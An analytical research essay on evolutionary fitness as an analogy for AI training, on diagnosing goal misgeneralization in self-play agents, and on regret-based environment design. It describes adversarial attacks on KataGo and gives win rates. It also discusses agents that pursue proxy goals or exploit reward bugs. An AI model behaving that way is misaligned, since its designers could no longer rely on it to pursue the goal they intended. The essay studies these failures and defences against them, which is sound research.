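Even in the first model, the winning strain is the one with the lower basic reproduction number (R0) in a disease-free population. R0 is the obvious measure of fitness, and Lion and Metz (2018), in *Beyond R0 maximisation*, describe a widespread belief that pathogens evolve to maximize it. In this example, S is 19 in a disease-free population, so R0 is about 4.5 for the severe strain and 2.7 for the mild one. The mild strain wins because selection takes place in a population that already has the disease.

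### The same form as a rated game

The condition on fitness turns out to be the condition for a transitive game. Since an established type X has a fitness of zero, ϕ(E(X)) must equal −ψ(X). For a mutant Y that appears in a population of X, this gives

sign ρ(Y, E(X)) = sign[ψ(Y) − ψ(X)]

So Y can invade exactly when it has the higher rating. *Frequency dependence 3.0* (Metz and Geritz, 2016) shows that the mutant's fitness is then ψ(Y) − ψ(X) multiplied by a positive factor that may depend on both types. The strength of the training signal varies in a similar way under Elo ratings.

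A single rating fails in more ways in biology than in symmetric zero-sum games. In those games, one agent's win is the other's loss, so only cycles can prevent a ranking by who beats whom. In biology, two types of organism may each be able to invade the other, or it may be that neither can, as the last two disease models show.

Dieckmann and Ferrière call the conditions for an optimization principle "infinitely rare" in the mathematical sense, which doesn't by itself show how rare they are in nature. But they also argue that frequency dependence affects many traits involved in foraging and reproduction. Metz and colleagues suspect that optimization principles appear so often in published models because modelers, deliberately or not, build them in.

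Optimization models often work well in practice, though. In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) attribute this to researchers having tested them only in correspondingly restricted settings. The definition is also demanding, since ψ has to work under every constraint on the available strategies. In the slides, Metz and colleagues note that a function can rise throughout evolution in one model without being an optimization principle. So when ψ doesn't exist, a function may still rise in a given model, but no single ranking of strategies works under every constraint.

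### In defense of fitness maximization

Biologists who describe selection as maximizing fitness can appeal to Ronald Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem of natural selection". On the usual reading, it predicts that a population's average fitness rises as it adapts. Dieckmann and Ferrière point out that this prediction requires each type's fitness to stay constant, which rules out frequency dependence. Fisher knew that average fitness can't keep rising, and argued that the gains are offset by a "deterioration" caused by mutations and environmental change. Dieckmann and Ferrière attribute the deterioration to changes in the evolving population itself. In the nest-site example, the mutant's 25% advantage disappears because its descendants end up competing with one another in the lottery.

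The biologist Alan Grafen has argued that selection leads individual organisms to behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he looks for mathematical links between this idea and the equations for gene frequencies.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no mutant can invade once it is common. Even without an optimization principle, such a strategy usually maximizes fitness in the environment it creates. Dieckmann and Ferrière call this a particular optimum rather than a universal one. It is similar to a Nash equilibrium. But we can't use this optimum to find the stable strategy, because we would first need to know which environment the strategy creates.

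Fitness can also guide selection at each step without being maximized over the whole process. Metz and Geritz describe evolution by small mutations with a selection gradient, which is the slope of a mutant's fitness as its traits vary slightly from those of the established population. One calculates the slope with the environment held fixed. The population then moves in a direction that depends on this gradient and on which mutations occur, and the environment changes with it. The self-play gradient is calculated the same way, with the current opponent in place of the current environment. This seems to be the right way to defend talk of fitness maximization, but it gives natural selection only an objective that changes at every step, as in self-play.

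### A target or a measure?

In a post, Sotala argues that fitness isn't a target. Suppose a breeder who wants pale wings starts with 100 moths and breeds all of those with two copies of the pale version of a gene, three quarters of those with one copy, and half of those with none. If 60% of the gene copies are pale at the start, and each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, then each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5. The breeder was selecting for color, and the pale version's higher fitness measures how strongly the breeder favored it. In industrial England, birds did the selecting. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they were harder to see, and pale ones returned when the air cleared.

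The academic paper *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) reaches a similar view. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as measuring the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

If Sotala is right, we should expect humans to want the things that selection favored, such as sex, having children and protecting them, rather than genetic fitness itself. Most people do want these things. Sotala also disputes that contraception broke a link between sex and reproduction, because people had always limited the size of their families by other means, including infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. AI training usually keeps its criterion constant, so Sotala expects AI systems to be more likely than humans to pursue what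 they were selected for.

One commenter on Sotala's post points out that animals selected for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat have also been selected throughout for "long fur if it's cold, otherwise short". In principle, one could write out fitness as a single enormous strategy of this kind. Another commenter compares evolution to the training of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, where a tactic might work early in training and then fail once opponents learn to defend against it. On this view, inner misalignment does not depend on a constant environment.

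Sotala answers that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas natural selection can completely reverse what it favors. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals and take over. Bacteria that make only the antidote then do better because they save energy. Next, bacteria that make neither do better, until the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

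That comparison doesn't seem right. The bacteria compete as in rock-paper-scissors, but the rule for scoring outcomes never reverses, since surviving offspring always count the same, just as a win does in self-play. We can't use that rule to rank the strategies, though, until we specify the competition. The commenter's enormous strategy has the same problem, because it would have to include a response to every possible population, and which responses matter depends on which populations occur.

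Sotala's better argument is that our ancestors' brains couldn't represent genetic fitness as a goal, so selection gave them many separate drives, whereas an AI developer could train a more capable system on one explicit goal from the start. The commenter who raised AlphaGo doubts that this would be enough, and predicts that even AlphaGo has many drives for particular situations and little abstract drive to win. Neither offers evidence from inside AlphaGo's network.

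### What is left of the analogy

People also disagree about how badly humans do by evolution's standard, partly because they measure it differently. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* roughly counts copies of human genes, and by that measure humans are enormously successful. But selection changes a gene's share of the population, which can fall even as the number of copies grows. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares claims that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value, a claim that doesn't depend on which measure is used.

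Evolution is still an example of a selection process that produced minds with goals of their own. Even without a fixed objective over the whole of evolution, fitness in today's environment is well defined. Someone who has no children, and doesn't help relatives to have more, has low fitness by any of these measures and may be happy about it. But evolution isn't a good example of optimization on "a very exact, very simple loss function", which is how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it in a passage quoted in the comments on Sotala's post.

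The lack of a fixed objective also makes it harder to explain why a trait no longer helps. With a fixed objective, a useless trait may be a proxy that worked in training and failed elsewhere, as moving right did in CoinRun. Under frequency dependence, the trait may have been what selection favored until the population changed. A bacterium that still makes an antidote after the toxin has disappeared is wasting energy because selection no longer favors the antidote, not because the antidote was a bad proxy.

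## How could goal misgeneralization be recognized in an agent trained by self-play?

Experimenters changed the CoinRun agent's situation by moving the coin, and they can change a self-play agent's situation by giving it a new opponent. But losing to a new opponent doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal, because the opponent may be better or the agent may play badly in unfamiliar positions.

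### Three tests

Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which a model behaved well in training and badly in a new setting, and in which one could attribute the bad behavior to a goal. For an agent from self-play, this suggests three tests:

1. The agent still plays skillfully against the new opponent.
2. Its play fits some specific goal other than winning.
3. Pursuing that goal would have won games against its training opponents.

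If the agent no longer plays skillfully, its failure may just be incompetence. Saying that it had a different goal doesn't explain a loss unless someone can name that goal. Pursuing that goal should also have won games in training, since otherwise it's hard to see why training would have produced it.

Each test needs a baseline. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collects apples, along with shields that protect it from monsters. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless, and agents that trained on long episodes pick them up about as often as an agent that moves at random. The random agent's rate is the baseline for an agent that isn't looking for shields. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on the suspected wrong goal, which it never uses in training. Its test mazes with keys and chests have at most three chests within reach,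 so an agent that carries more than three keys probably values keys too highly.

Scores against new opponents are much less informative. *Options as responses* (2019) tested several designs of self-play agent against strategies that none of them had met. Most designs did little better than a random agent, which gives no reason to attribute any goal to them. The most successful design won by small margins and played more cautiously than agents trained to exploit those strategies. Its only opponents in training had been as strong as itself, so caution made sense. A low score can therefore come from an agent that is skilled and trying to win.

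### The attacks on KataGo

The best-studied failures of self-play agents are in Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing itself. Its network proposes moves and has a separate output, the value head, that estimates the chance of winning. KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary started as a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't just imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones.

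The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hard-coded limit on passing stopped this completely, so the researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It also beats the unpatched program:

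| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. One move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer with 10 million visits. The adversary isn't stronger than KataGo at Go in general, since amateurs can beat it.

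One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine beat the strongest bot on the Go server KGS in 14 of 15 games. In the other game the capture also succeeded, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage so large that a top human player who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

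Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer recalls testing other programs after the problem first came up, around 2020 or 2021, and finding it in all of them.

### Defenses and later results

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

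Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued. Another was nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat KataGo again. For the last, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the architecture was to blame. New ring attacks beat all of these programs often:

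| Program under attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defenses helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier adversaries, and a new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. More search also helped the December 2023 network, whose adversary won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

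Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, but people have beaten Go programs since then. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats this as a first, which leaves out Pelrine's games. The match is weak evidence about KataGo's goals. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin relied on ordinary good play. He opened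 with a large standard sequence that used up space on the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and then protected his lead.

Ke Jie, another leading player, made a stronger claim on a livestream the following month. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people can now beat the top programs by making messy, foolish-looking moves, even when they give the program a nine-stone handicap. He may be describing the ring attack, but the article is a user's upload and includes no game records.

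### Did KataGo have the wrong goal?

The simplest explanation is that KataGo's goal is to win, to the extent it has a goal, and that it misjudges these positions. In games it loses to the ring attack, its value head typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, with the ring complete in one and open in the other. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. This looks like a local fault in how the network recognizes a group in danger.

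A group of stones dies when no empty points are left next to it. A commenter on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network may estimate this with a simple rule that passes counts from stone to stone. The rule would be right in over 99.9% of cases but could fail on a ring. Self-play produces few rings, so training would rarely correct the error. The commenter was more than 70% confident in the general idea, which included the claim that convolutional networks were at fault, but the transformer's losses are evidence against that claim.

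The rule would be a proxy that worked in training and failed later, much like "move right" in CoinRun. But it's a proxy for whether a group is safe, so an agent with exactly the right goal could still use it.

No other goal fits the losses well. A preference for large connected groups, for example, should have led KataGo to defend the ring harder. Giving away two stones doesn't serve any obvious goal, and Tseng and colleagues note that it wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule against repetition. The early passes fit another goal better, since KataGo might have been playing to be ahead under ordinary human scoring, in which players remove hopeless stones before they count. But that attack worked only against KataGo with little or no search, so a little planning was enough to correct the behavior.

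*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why planning matters here. Better predictions should help an agent that fails because it predicts badly, but they may make things worse if the agent plans toward the wrong goal, because it will pursue that goal more competently. More search made KataGo harder to beat, which suggests that it lost because it predicted badly. This evidence is only moderate, because search could also correct a biased evaluation. A deep enough search in Go reaches finished games, where the program applies the real rules.

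One could argue instead that KataGo never had the goal of beating every opponent. Its value head learned to predict the results of self-play games, so "99%" means a 99% chance of winning against a player like KataGo. Its search also uses its own network to suggest the opponent's moves. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because training against a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. On this view, KataGo learned to do what its training rewarded, which was to beat copies of itself, not the adversaries.

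This explains well why training left the weakness in place, but it doesn't describe the mistake itself very well. A player whose only goal was to beat its own copy would still have reason to save a ring that the copy could capture. And once KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions, its predictions changed dramatically within two months. If the old predictions had been right about self-play, these games shouldn't have changed them so much. It therefore seems more likely that KataGo misjudged the positions, and its losses aren't a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

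A further experiment could help settle this by putting the adversary's network into KataGo's search, so that KataGo could predict the adversary's moves as the adversary already predicts KataGo's. If KataGo then won easily, its main problem would be the assumption that its opponent plays as it does. If its estimated chance of winning still stayed high until the ring was nearly lost, the problem would be how it evaluates the position.

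### Overfitting in air hockey

The contrast between opponents was even sharper in a simulated air hockey tournament for robot arms. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained two agents with the same algorithm and rewards. Each agent received +⅔ for a goal, −1 for conceding one, and −⅓ for a fault such as holding on to the puck too long. One agent trained only against a baseline program from the organizers. The other trained by self-play against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents, to which newer versions of the agent were continually added.

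| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained on the baseline vs. baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent vs. baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Agent trained on the baseline vs. self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

We can't tell from the scores whether the first agent learned "beat the baseline" instead of "win at air hockey", because they don't measure whether it kept its skills against the stronger agent. It may have aimed accurate shots at a spot that the baseline always left open, which would be a specific goal that worked in training. Or it may have been unable to reach the puck in time. Orsula calls the agent overfitted, which covers both possibilities.

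The agent also had a fixed base objective, its expected return against the baseline, and it scored more than twice as high on it as the self-play agent did. So far as we can tell, it learned what its training rewarded. The problem was the choice of opponent, which is a failure of outer alignment if the designers wanted an agent that could beat other teams.

### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

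An agent can also pass all three tests without having learned the wrong goal. This can happen when researchers look for weaknesses in agents that play cooperative games, where both players receive the same reward. The usual method trains an adversary to lower its partner's reward. In Go, this is the same as trying to win, but in a cooperative game the adversary also lowers its own reward.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and define it as behavior that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game and results from giving the agent some other objective to optimize. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. To look for different ways to play, one existing method trains agents to do well with their usual partners and badly with others. Its agents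 scored 240 with their usual partners but 1.25 with others, because they blocked the plate dispenser so their partner couldn't finish a dish.

Diagnosing goal misgeneralization requires comparing an agent's behavior with the loss used in training, which may differ from the payoff of the game. The Overcooked agents' loss rewarded blocking an unfamiliar partner, so their blocking is not goal misgeneralization. Someone who knew only the rules of the game might mistake it for that, because the agents competently pursue a specific goal other than serving food, and that goal brought success in training.

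Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be sensible partners for somebody. If Oᵢ is the adversarial objective for agent i, they choose its policy πᵢ to

maximize Oᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ), where πᵢ is a best response to at least one possible partner

Suppose the victim can play A or B, and its partner can play C, D or E. A–C and B–D score 1 for both players, A–D and B–C score 0, and E always scores −1. An ordinary adversary always plays E, which teaches the victim nothing useful. The new constraint rules out E because it is never a best response. If the victim always plays A, the adversary will choose D, which is a best response to B. This teaches the victim to play B more often. In the only equilibrium, the victim plays A and B half the time each, which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with any sensible partner.

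It's hard to impose this constraint directly on a neural network, so their method, rational policy gradient, gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary, with parameters θ, only tries to raise its own reward U when it plays with the manipulator, whose parameters are θᴹ. The manipulator tries to make what the adversary learns serve the adversarial objective O:

θ′ = θ + α∇U(θ, θᴹ), with the gradient taken in θ

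θᴹ ← θᴹ + β∇O(θ′), with the gradient taken in θᴹ

Here α and β are step sizes. The manipulator computes how a change in its own play would alter the adversary's next update, and how that update would affect O. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

With this method, agents in the same Overcooked kitchen scored 240 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. The earlier low scores came from sabotage, since this kitchen allows few incompatible ways to play. The method also revealed a real weakness in an agent trained by ordinary self-play. That agent's play depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and its score fell from 240 to 4.6 with a partner that moved counterclockwise.

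In another game, two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same color. Ordinary adversaries collected no coins, so every agent, fragile or robust, scored 0 against them. A version of rational policy gradient searched for partners with whom the tested agent did badly but another agent did well. With these partners, a self-play agent scored 0.16, down from 0.98 in training. An agent trained by a related version of the method scored 0.84, down from 0.93.

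### An experiment to separate winning from capturing

No published experiment seems to test directly for goal misgeneralization in self-play. The Go and air hockey experiments measured whether agents lost, and were not designed to distinguish the goal of winning from a specific proxy.

Capturing pieces would be a good proxy goal to test. In many board games the player who captures more pieces usually wins, so self-play could reward capturing and winning about equally. One suitable game is Breakthrough, in which each side has only pawns and the first to get a pawn to the far side wins. Agents would train by self-play on a board small enough for a computer to solve completely, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

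Solving the game avoids the problem of the missing base objective. When exactly one move leads to a forced win, that move is right whoever the opponent is, so researchers don't have to choose a set of opponents as the standard. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) similarly used a game with known optimal play to study how well agents perform against new opponents. Defenders trained with a learning attacker did noticeably better against an unfamiliar attacker than defenders trained only against the optimal attacker.

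The main test would use pairs of positions. Both positions in a pair have one winning move, but only one also offers a capture that throws away the win. Suppose that an agent finds the winning move 95% of the time when there's nothing to capture and 60% of the time when there is. If each position has nine losing moves and the agent's mistakes were spread evenly among them, it would choose the capture about 4% of the time when one is available. If it chose the capture 35% of the time, it would clearly be drawn to captures.

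The agent might still capture because it wrongly expects capturing to win, which would again be misjudgment. Some of the positions should therefore offer a win in one move, which any competent agent can recognize. The researchers should also turn off any built-in search, because a search for wins would find these moves whatever the network had learned.

To check that the test works, the experimenters could train other agents by self-play with a reward only for captures. The test should easily distinguish these from agents trained on many positions in which capturing loses. Orsula similarly trained aggressive and defensive air hockey agents with different rewards, but for a practical purpose. The experimenters could also give the agent its goal as an input, so that they know which goal it was supposed to pursue in each game. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*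 (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022) did this with agents whose opponents were periodic copies of themselves.

The capture-trained agents could also play against saved opponents from each stage of the original agent's self-play, to test whether capturing would have worked during training. If they won about as often as the original agent did at a given stage, capturing was a good proxy at that stage. Capturing might have worked early on and stopped working once opponents learned to sacrifice pawns. In that case, the agent would have kept an outdated goal even though training had begun to penalize it.

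Finally, the researchers could freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it, as in Go. If the adversary won by offering pawns, that would suggest the agent had learned to seek captures, but the agent's value head would provide stronger evidence. If the value head correctly rated the winning move above the capture and the agent captured anyway, misjudging the position couldn't explain the choice.

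## Does goal misgeneralization stay well defined when an adversary chooses the training tasks?

An adversary can make training harder by choosing the agent's tasks, without playing against it. In a maze, for example, the adversary might place the walls and a piece of cheese, while the agent steers a mouse and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The mazes change throughout training in response to the agent's weaknesses, as a self-play opponent does. But the reward function stays the same, so we can still ask whether the agent learned to pursue the cheese or something else.

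### Choosing levels by regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design. Programmers write the reward function and list what can vary, such as the positions of the walls. A level is a complete setting θ of these free parameters. A rule then chooses levels based on the agent's current policy, and the agent trains on them as usual.

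The simplest rule is domain randomization, which draws levels at random whatever the agent does. Random walls rarely form an interesting maze. Another rule chooses the levels on which the agent earns the least, but these include levels that nobody could solve, such as a maze with the goal walled off. Dennis and colleagues instead choose levels by regret, the gap between the policy's expected return V on a level and the best possible return there:

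G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) over all policies π′ − V(π; θ)

An unsolvable level has zero regret, because every policy does equally badly on it.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same levels. The level generator's score is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. The generator gains nothing from an impossible level, and has to find harder levels as the first agent masters the easy ones. If training reaches an equilibrium, the first agent has a minimax-regret policy, meaning its regret on its worst level is as small as possible.

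Dennis and colleagues prove that this standard favors policies that succeed wherever success is possible, as long as such a policy exists and success is clearly better than failure. Suppose every success scores between 9 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds whenever it can has a regret of at most 1 on any level, while one that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 8 there.

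### Moving tasks and a missing objective

Suppose there are only two mazes, one with the cheese in the corner and one with it elsewhere. A policy that goes to the cheese gets a reward of 1 in both, while one that goes to the corner gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Going to the cheese is therefore optimal for any mix of the two mazes the adversary chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, no policy is best against every opponent.

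The same is true of larger sets of mazes if the agent can see the whole level, because it can then act differently in each one. A single policy can then be optimal on every level. The average return that the agent trains on changes whenever the adversary changes the levels, but that policy maximizes all of these averages. The averages may still rank imperfect policies differently, since one policy might do better in long corridors and another in open rooms. Worst-case regret gives a single ranking because it is a fixed function of the policy, as worst-case payoff is for games.

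A learning adversary can make training unstable even when the standard stays fixed, so training may not meet that standard. PAIRED's level generator is trained to raise the regret that the first agent is trained to lower. Their joint training generally isn't gradient descent on one function, and it may cycle.

### The 2025 theorems

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues applied this approach to goal misgeneralization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call the training reward function, R, the true goal and compare it with a proxy goal, R̃, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing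 if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best return under R.

In their setting, a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training may stop at any policy within ε of the best score.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return on a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

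V(π; training) ≥ best possible V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible V(deployment) − βC

The policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most α on average in training. For example, if 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.9, it loses more than 0.9 there.

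This shows only that training could stop at such a policy. More precise training also helps, because a policy within ε of the best training score has an average regret of at most ε/α on the distinguishing levels in training. With α at 1%, an ε of 0.001 limits that regret to 0.1. Ordinary training can therefore work, but it has to be more precise when the distinguishing levels are rarer.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then

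V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε

The proof requires a policy that is optimal on every level, which makes the smallest possible worst-case regret zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of levels. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, the bound becomes ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

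The second theorem guarantees that the agent will earn reward on the levels the adversary could have chosen, and its proof never uses the proxy goal. This rules out goal misgeneralization on those levels. It does not establish inner alignment in the stricter sense, because the theorem does not constrain what the network represents internally, and a mesa-optimizer with a different objective might still behave differently outside those levels.

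### Three mazes

The experiments used mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, in which most squares had a 25% chance of being a wall.

| Maze | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
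| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

These classifications are approximate. For example, a maze with the cheese away from the corner isn't distinguishing if walls cut the cheese off.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and compared three training methods:

- Domain randomization draws every level from this mix.
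- Robust prioritized level replay, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels.
- ACCEL also edits the stored levels, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

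The last two methods don't train a second agent as PAIRED does, so they need another way to estimate regret. One estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts its current average. The other calculates the best possible return exactly, by finding the shortest path to the cheese or by checking 21,600 possible orders in which to collect keys and chests. This exact calculation wouldn't be available for most real tasks, but it shows what a better estimator could achieve.

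### Results

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. (In CoinRun, 2% was enough to prevent the failure.) These agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they weren't simply incompetent.

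The regret-based methods usually generalized correctly even when distinguishing levels were rarer. In the corner maze, all of them did so when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, even 1 level in 100,000. This worked because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese isn't in the corner. Once such a level appeared, the adversary stored it and trained the mouse on edited copies.

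Training longer with domain randomization was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. In the dish maze with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. But when those levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The comparison slightly favors the regret-based methods because the step count leaves out the extra play they use to evaluate levels, which roughly doubled the running time. But domain randomization had 7.5 times as many steps, so the advantage still seems real.

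The 1% and 10% thresholds probably depend heavily on the details of the task, so they shouldn't be taken as general rules. In the dish maze, the network received six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make it more likely to learn the dish as a proxy goal. With one copy of each, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomization. The extra copies made domain randomization much less robust but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

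Some agents trained with the regret-based methods also failed. When the researchers kept the walls fixed and moved the cheese from square to square, these agents didn't reach it on certain squares.

### When the adversary chooses badly

The main failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when regret was estimated from past returns. An agent rarely opens many chests by chance when there are only three, so the highest return it has achieved may be far below the best possible. If an agent usually opens one of three chests and has never opened more, its estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. On an ordinary level, the same agent might average two chests and have once opened three, for an estimated regret of one. The adversary would then choose the ordinary level, where the agent has less to learn about the value of keys. ACCEL's edits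 made this worse by filling its store with more of the wrong levels.

Later work still relies on estimates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy. *TRACED* (2025) describes another common estimator, positive value loss, which averages how much better an episode went than the agent's value estimates predicted. *Dreaming in Code* instead favors levels that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered.

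All of these methods could miss a firmly established proxy. If a mouse always goes to the corner and correctly predicts that it will get no reward, it never gets more reward than it expects and never solves the level. An estimator that uses only the agent's own attempts can't distinguish this level from an impossible one. PAIRED's second agent might solve the level and show that it is possible, but *PACE* (2026) presents level replay as a response to the inefficiency of training that second agent. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still states the theoretical guarantee that, given suitable rewards, the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the level generator reach a Nash equilibrium.

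Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested adversaries that minimized the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored in the corner maze were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn corner levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

Perfect training wouldn't have solved this, because if even one level is unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero and therefore counts as optimal. Expected return against one's own copy failed to distinguish between policies for a similar reason. *COvolve* (2026), which sets policies and environments written by language models against each other in a zero-sum game, still gives an adversary that minimizes performance as a simple example of environment design.

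### What the guarantee assumes

The adversary must be able to reach distinguishing levels. When none of the training levels were distinguishing, the regret-based methods also failed, unless ACCEL could create some through its edits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ sharply in some other situation, training may produce a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong goal there.

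The reward function must also be right on rare levels, which may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose a bug gives a large reward for walking into a certain wall in 1 maze in 100,000. Random training would almost never encounter it. But an agent that ignores the bug has high regret in that maze, so a good adversary would find the maze and train the agent to exploit the bug. The agent would have learned the rewarded goal correctly, so this would be an outer alignment problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. They also argue that minimax regret should work better as AI systems become more capable, because they will make better adversaries. That seems plausible for finding rare levels, but a better adversary would also be better at finding mistakes in the reward.

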